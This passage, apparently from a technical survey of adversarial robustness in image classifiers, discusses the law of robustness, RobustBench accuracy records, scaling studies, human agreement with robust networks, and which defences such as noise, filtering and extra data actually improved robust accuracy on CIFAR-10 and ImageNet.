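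CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 values each, so Nn is about 154 million. The table gives √(Nn/p) for three of the network sizes that Bartoldson and colleagues trained. The last column replaces 3,072 with 20, the rough estimate given earlier for the dimension of one class.

| Parameters | Minimum L with 3,072 dimensions | Minimum L with 20 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 million | 5.1 | 0.41 |
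| 53 million | 1.7 | 0.14 |
| 316 million | 0.70 | 0.06 |

These values are for a cube of images scaled to a diagonal of 1. With L = 5.1, every fitted image would be at least a fifth of the diagonal from the boundary, or about 11 in the usual L2 units. An attack that changes each value by up to 8/255 moves an image by at most 1.74. If photographs were spread through the cube like random noise, then under the law even the smallest of these networks could be very robust.

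Photographs are not spread out like that, and it is unclear what number of dimensions, n, to use for them. Fewer dimensions weaken the requirement, but a smaller spread strengthens it. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a sphere of radius r behaves as if it had n/r² dimensions, so 20 dimensions at a radius of 0.1 would count as 2,000.

*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) gives a version of the law with explicit constants. For 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, it applies only if the training error is at least 0.69 below the noise level, on a scale where coin-flip labels have a noise level of 1. Even then, the constant multiplying the bound is less than 1/500, apart from a factor that depends on the distribution. The law is therefore more informative about how the required network size grows than about any particular network.

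The law's premises also leave out much of what robust accuracy measures. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops one of them, the isoperimetric condition. Label noise is harder to drop, because without it the model might be able to represent a smooth classifier with no errors. The law also doesn't apply if training stops before the model fits the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments in which early stopping improved robustness.

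The Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere, which may be far from every image, while an attacker needs a steep slope near an image. The law also concerns only the training data. The model made of bumps fits every training point smoothly, but its output is zero away from them, so it may be useless on new images. A large network can be smooth but need not be. The ordinary WideResNet-28-10 has about 36 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 0%.

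### Robust accuracy today

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues maintain the standard tables of robust accuracy in *RobustBench*. They test each network with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, and lower its score if someone finds a better attack. The next table gives the best result up to each year, for L∞ changes of the stated size.

| Up to | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 59.53% | 29.22% |
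| 2020 | 65.87% | 38.14% |
| 2022 | 66.56% | 47.60% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 59.68% |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 59.68% |

The leading networks score 93.68% on CIFAR-10 and 78.62% on ImageNet when the images are unaltered. On adversarially altered ImageNet images, the best accuracy was 59.56% in February 2023 and has barely improved since, with a gain of six images out of the 5,000 in the test.

RobustBench's tables may miss recent work. When Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, checked RobustBench's code in August 2025, the last change was dated 31 March. But *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) still treats 73.71% as the CIFAR-10 record.

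Bunzel's higher figure of 75.28% is for a network called MeanSparse, which RobustBench lists at 73.10%. Bunzel reports accuracy under AutoAttack, while RobustBench reports the lowest accuracy found under any known attack, which probably explains the difference.

### Scaling up, and images that people misread

The record of 73.71% comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who wanted to know how far larger networks and more data could raise it. They adversarially trained eight network sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million artificial CIFAR-10 images. The images came from generators of varying quality. The researchers then fitted the test loss with the formula

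loss = A/P^α + B/D^β + E,

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of images. Better artificial images lower B and E. As P and D grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero and only E remains.

Even with perfect artificial images, the fitted curve levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90%. Getting close to that would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The paper's best network used a little over 10²¹, so this estimate extrapolates the curve by a factor of nearly a billion.

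In a small study of images attacked to fool that network, they estimated that people would also score only about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer fitted their original labels. One image of a horse, for example, no longer looked like one. RobustBench still scores such an image against its original label, which is the corrupted-instance test described earlier, so it would count a perfect classifier's answer as an error. This limit depends on the network under attack, because changes that fool robust networks are much more likely to mislead people than changes that fool ordinary networks.

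The 90% limit does not explain why networks are stuck near 74%. Since 2024, progress has been mainly in efficiency. Stalder and colleagues came close to the record with about 35% of the training computation by adding random noise to each image, then smoothing the image with an edge-preserving filter. Their network scored 74.32% under AutoAttack, but 73.00% under a version that averages over the noise, which is a fairer test of a randomised defence. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 90.12%, about 3.6 points below the record holder's.

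A network that matched people's accuracy under attack could still have different decision boundaries from theirs. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet networks confidently disagreed. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. On the pictures made to set a network against one of the others, the network's answer matched a person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants matched that person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

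Exactly one of the two disagreeing networks matches whatever a person chooses, so the networks' average agreement with people had to be close to 50%. In a fairer comparison, 17 other robust networks that played no part in making the pictures agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Adversarial training can therefore push the boundary away from photographs and still leave it in a different place from the human one.

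### Which predicted remedies worked

The geometric accounts imply different remedies. If the boundary tilts because of overfitting, stronger regularisation should help. If the easiest attacks leave the data manifold, removing the off-manifold part of an image should help. The codimension argument implies that more data is needed, and the law of robustness implies that more parameters are needed.

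Stalder and colleagues tested most of these changes on CIFAR-10. The first three rows below start from a network without adversarial training, and the others start from adversarially trained networks. All figures are robust accuracies under L∞ perturbations of about 8/255. When a defence uses noise, the attack accounts for it.

| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Add the filter | 0.2% | 1.2% |
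| Add noise | 0.2% | 12.0% |
| Add noise, then the filter | 0.2% | 18.9% |
| Use a network with about six times as many parameters | 58.28% | 61.60% |
| Use 20 million artificial images instead of 1 million, and train six times as long | 61.60% | 64.40% |
| Add noise and the filter to the last network | 64.40% | 70.9% |

Regularisation with a weight penalty is already part of the leading recipe for adversarial training, and there is little sign that it can replace the rest of the recipe. Tanay and Griffin's view that overfitting causes the tilt also implies that removing the tilt should not reduce accuracy. Bunzel found that robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet, than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Only two robust networks were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by less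 than half a point.

Some of that loss comes from having too little data, though. In RobustBench's tables, a large network design, WideResNet-70-16, scored 85.29% on unaltered images when adversarially trained without extra data in 2020. A 2023 version trained on artificial images reached 93.25%, within about two points of a comparable ordinary network. Robust networks are still less accurate on unaltered images, contrary to the prediction that robustness would not reduce accuracy, but the gap is shrinking.

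**Removing off-manifold components** works poorly by itself. The filter raised robust accuracy by just one point, but this is not a clean test because the filter only smooths an image and does not project it onto the data manifold. Even a filter that shrinks off-manifold changes tenfold gives no protection if the network trained on its output becomes ten times as steep in those directions.

MeanSparse applies a similar idea inside a trained network by suppressing small variations in its features. In RobustBench's tables, all six MeanSparse networks score lower than the unmodified networks of the same design. The early gains seem to have come from making attacks harder to find rather than from moving the boundary.

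Stalder and colleagues argue that filtering and noise stop different errors. A filter pulls an altered image back towards the original, so it fails when an error lies very close to the original. Noise knocks the altered image out of a thin error region but not out of a wide one. They infer from their results that some thin error regions always extend close to the images, but they call this untested. They also suspect that the filter hides some weaknesses from standard attacks, although it still gave a real improvement against an attack designed to get around this.

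**More data** improves robustness, as predicted, provided the training is adversarial. RobustBench's entries for WideResNet-70-16 give a cleaner comparison than the last table, where training time also changed. In one 2020 study, extra data raised the model's robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. The 2023 version reached 70.69%.

Larger networks also do better on the same data, as we would expect from the law of robustness. But Bartoldson and colleagues beat the previous record by about one point with a network a third of the size and the same amount of computation. They found that when the artificial images are good, the number of parameters and the number of images should grow at about the same rate.

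None of this tests the law's formula. Bubeck and Sellke speculatively estimated that a robust ImageNet network would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters. The leading networks that Reznik and colleagues tested have about 200 million, at least 50 times fewer.
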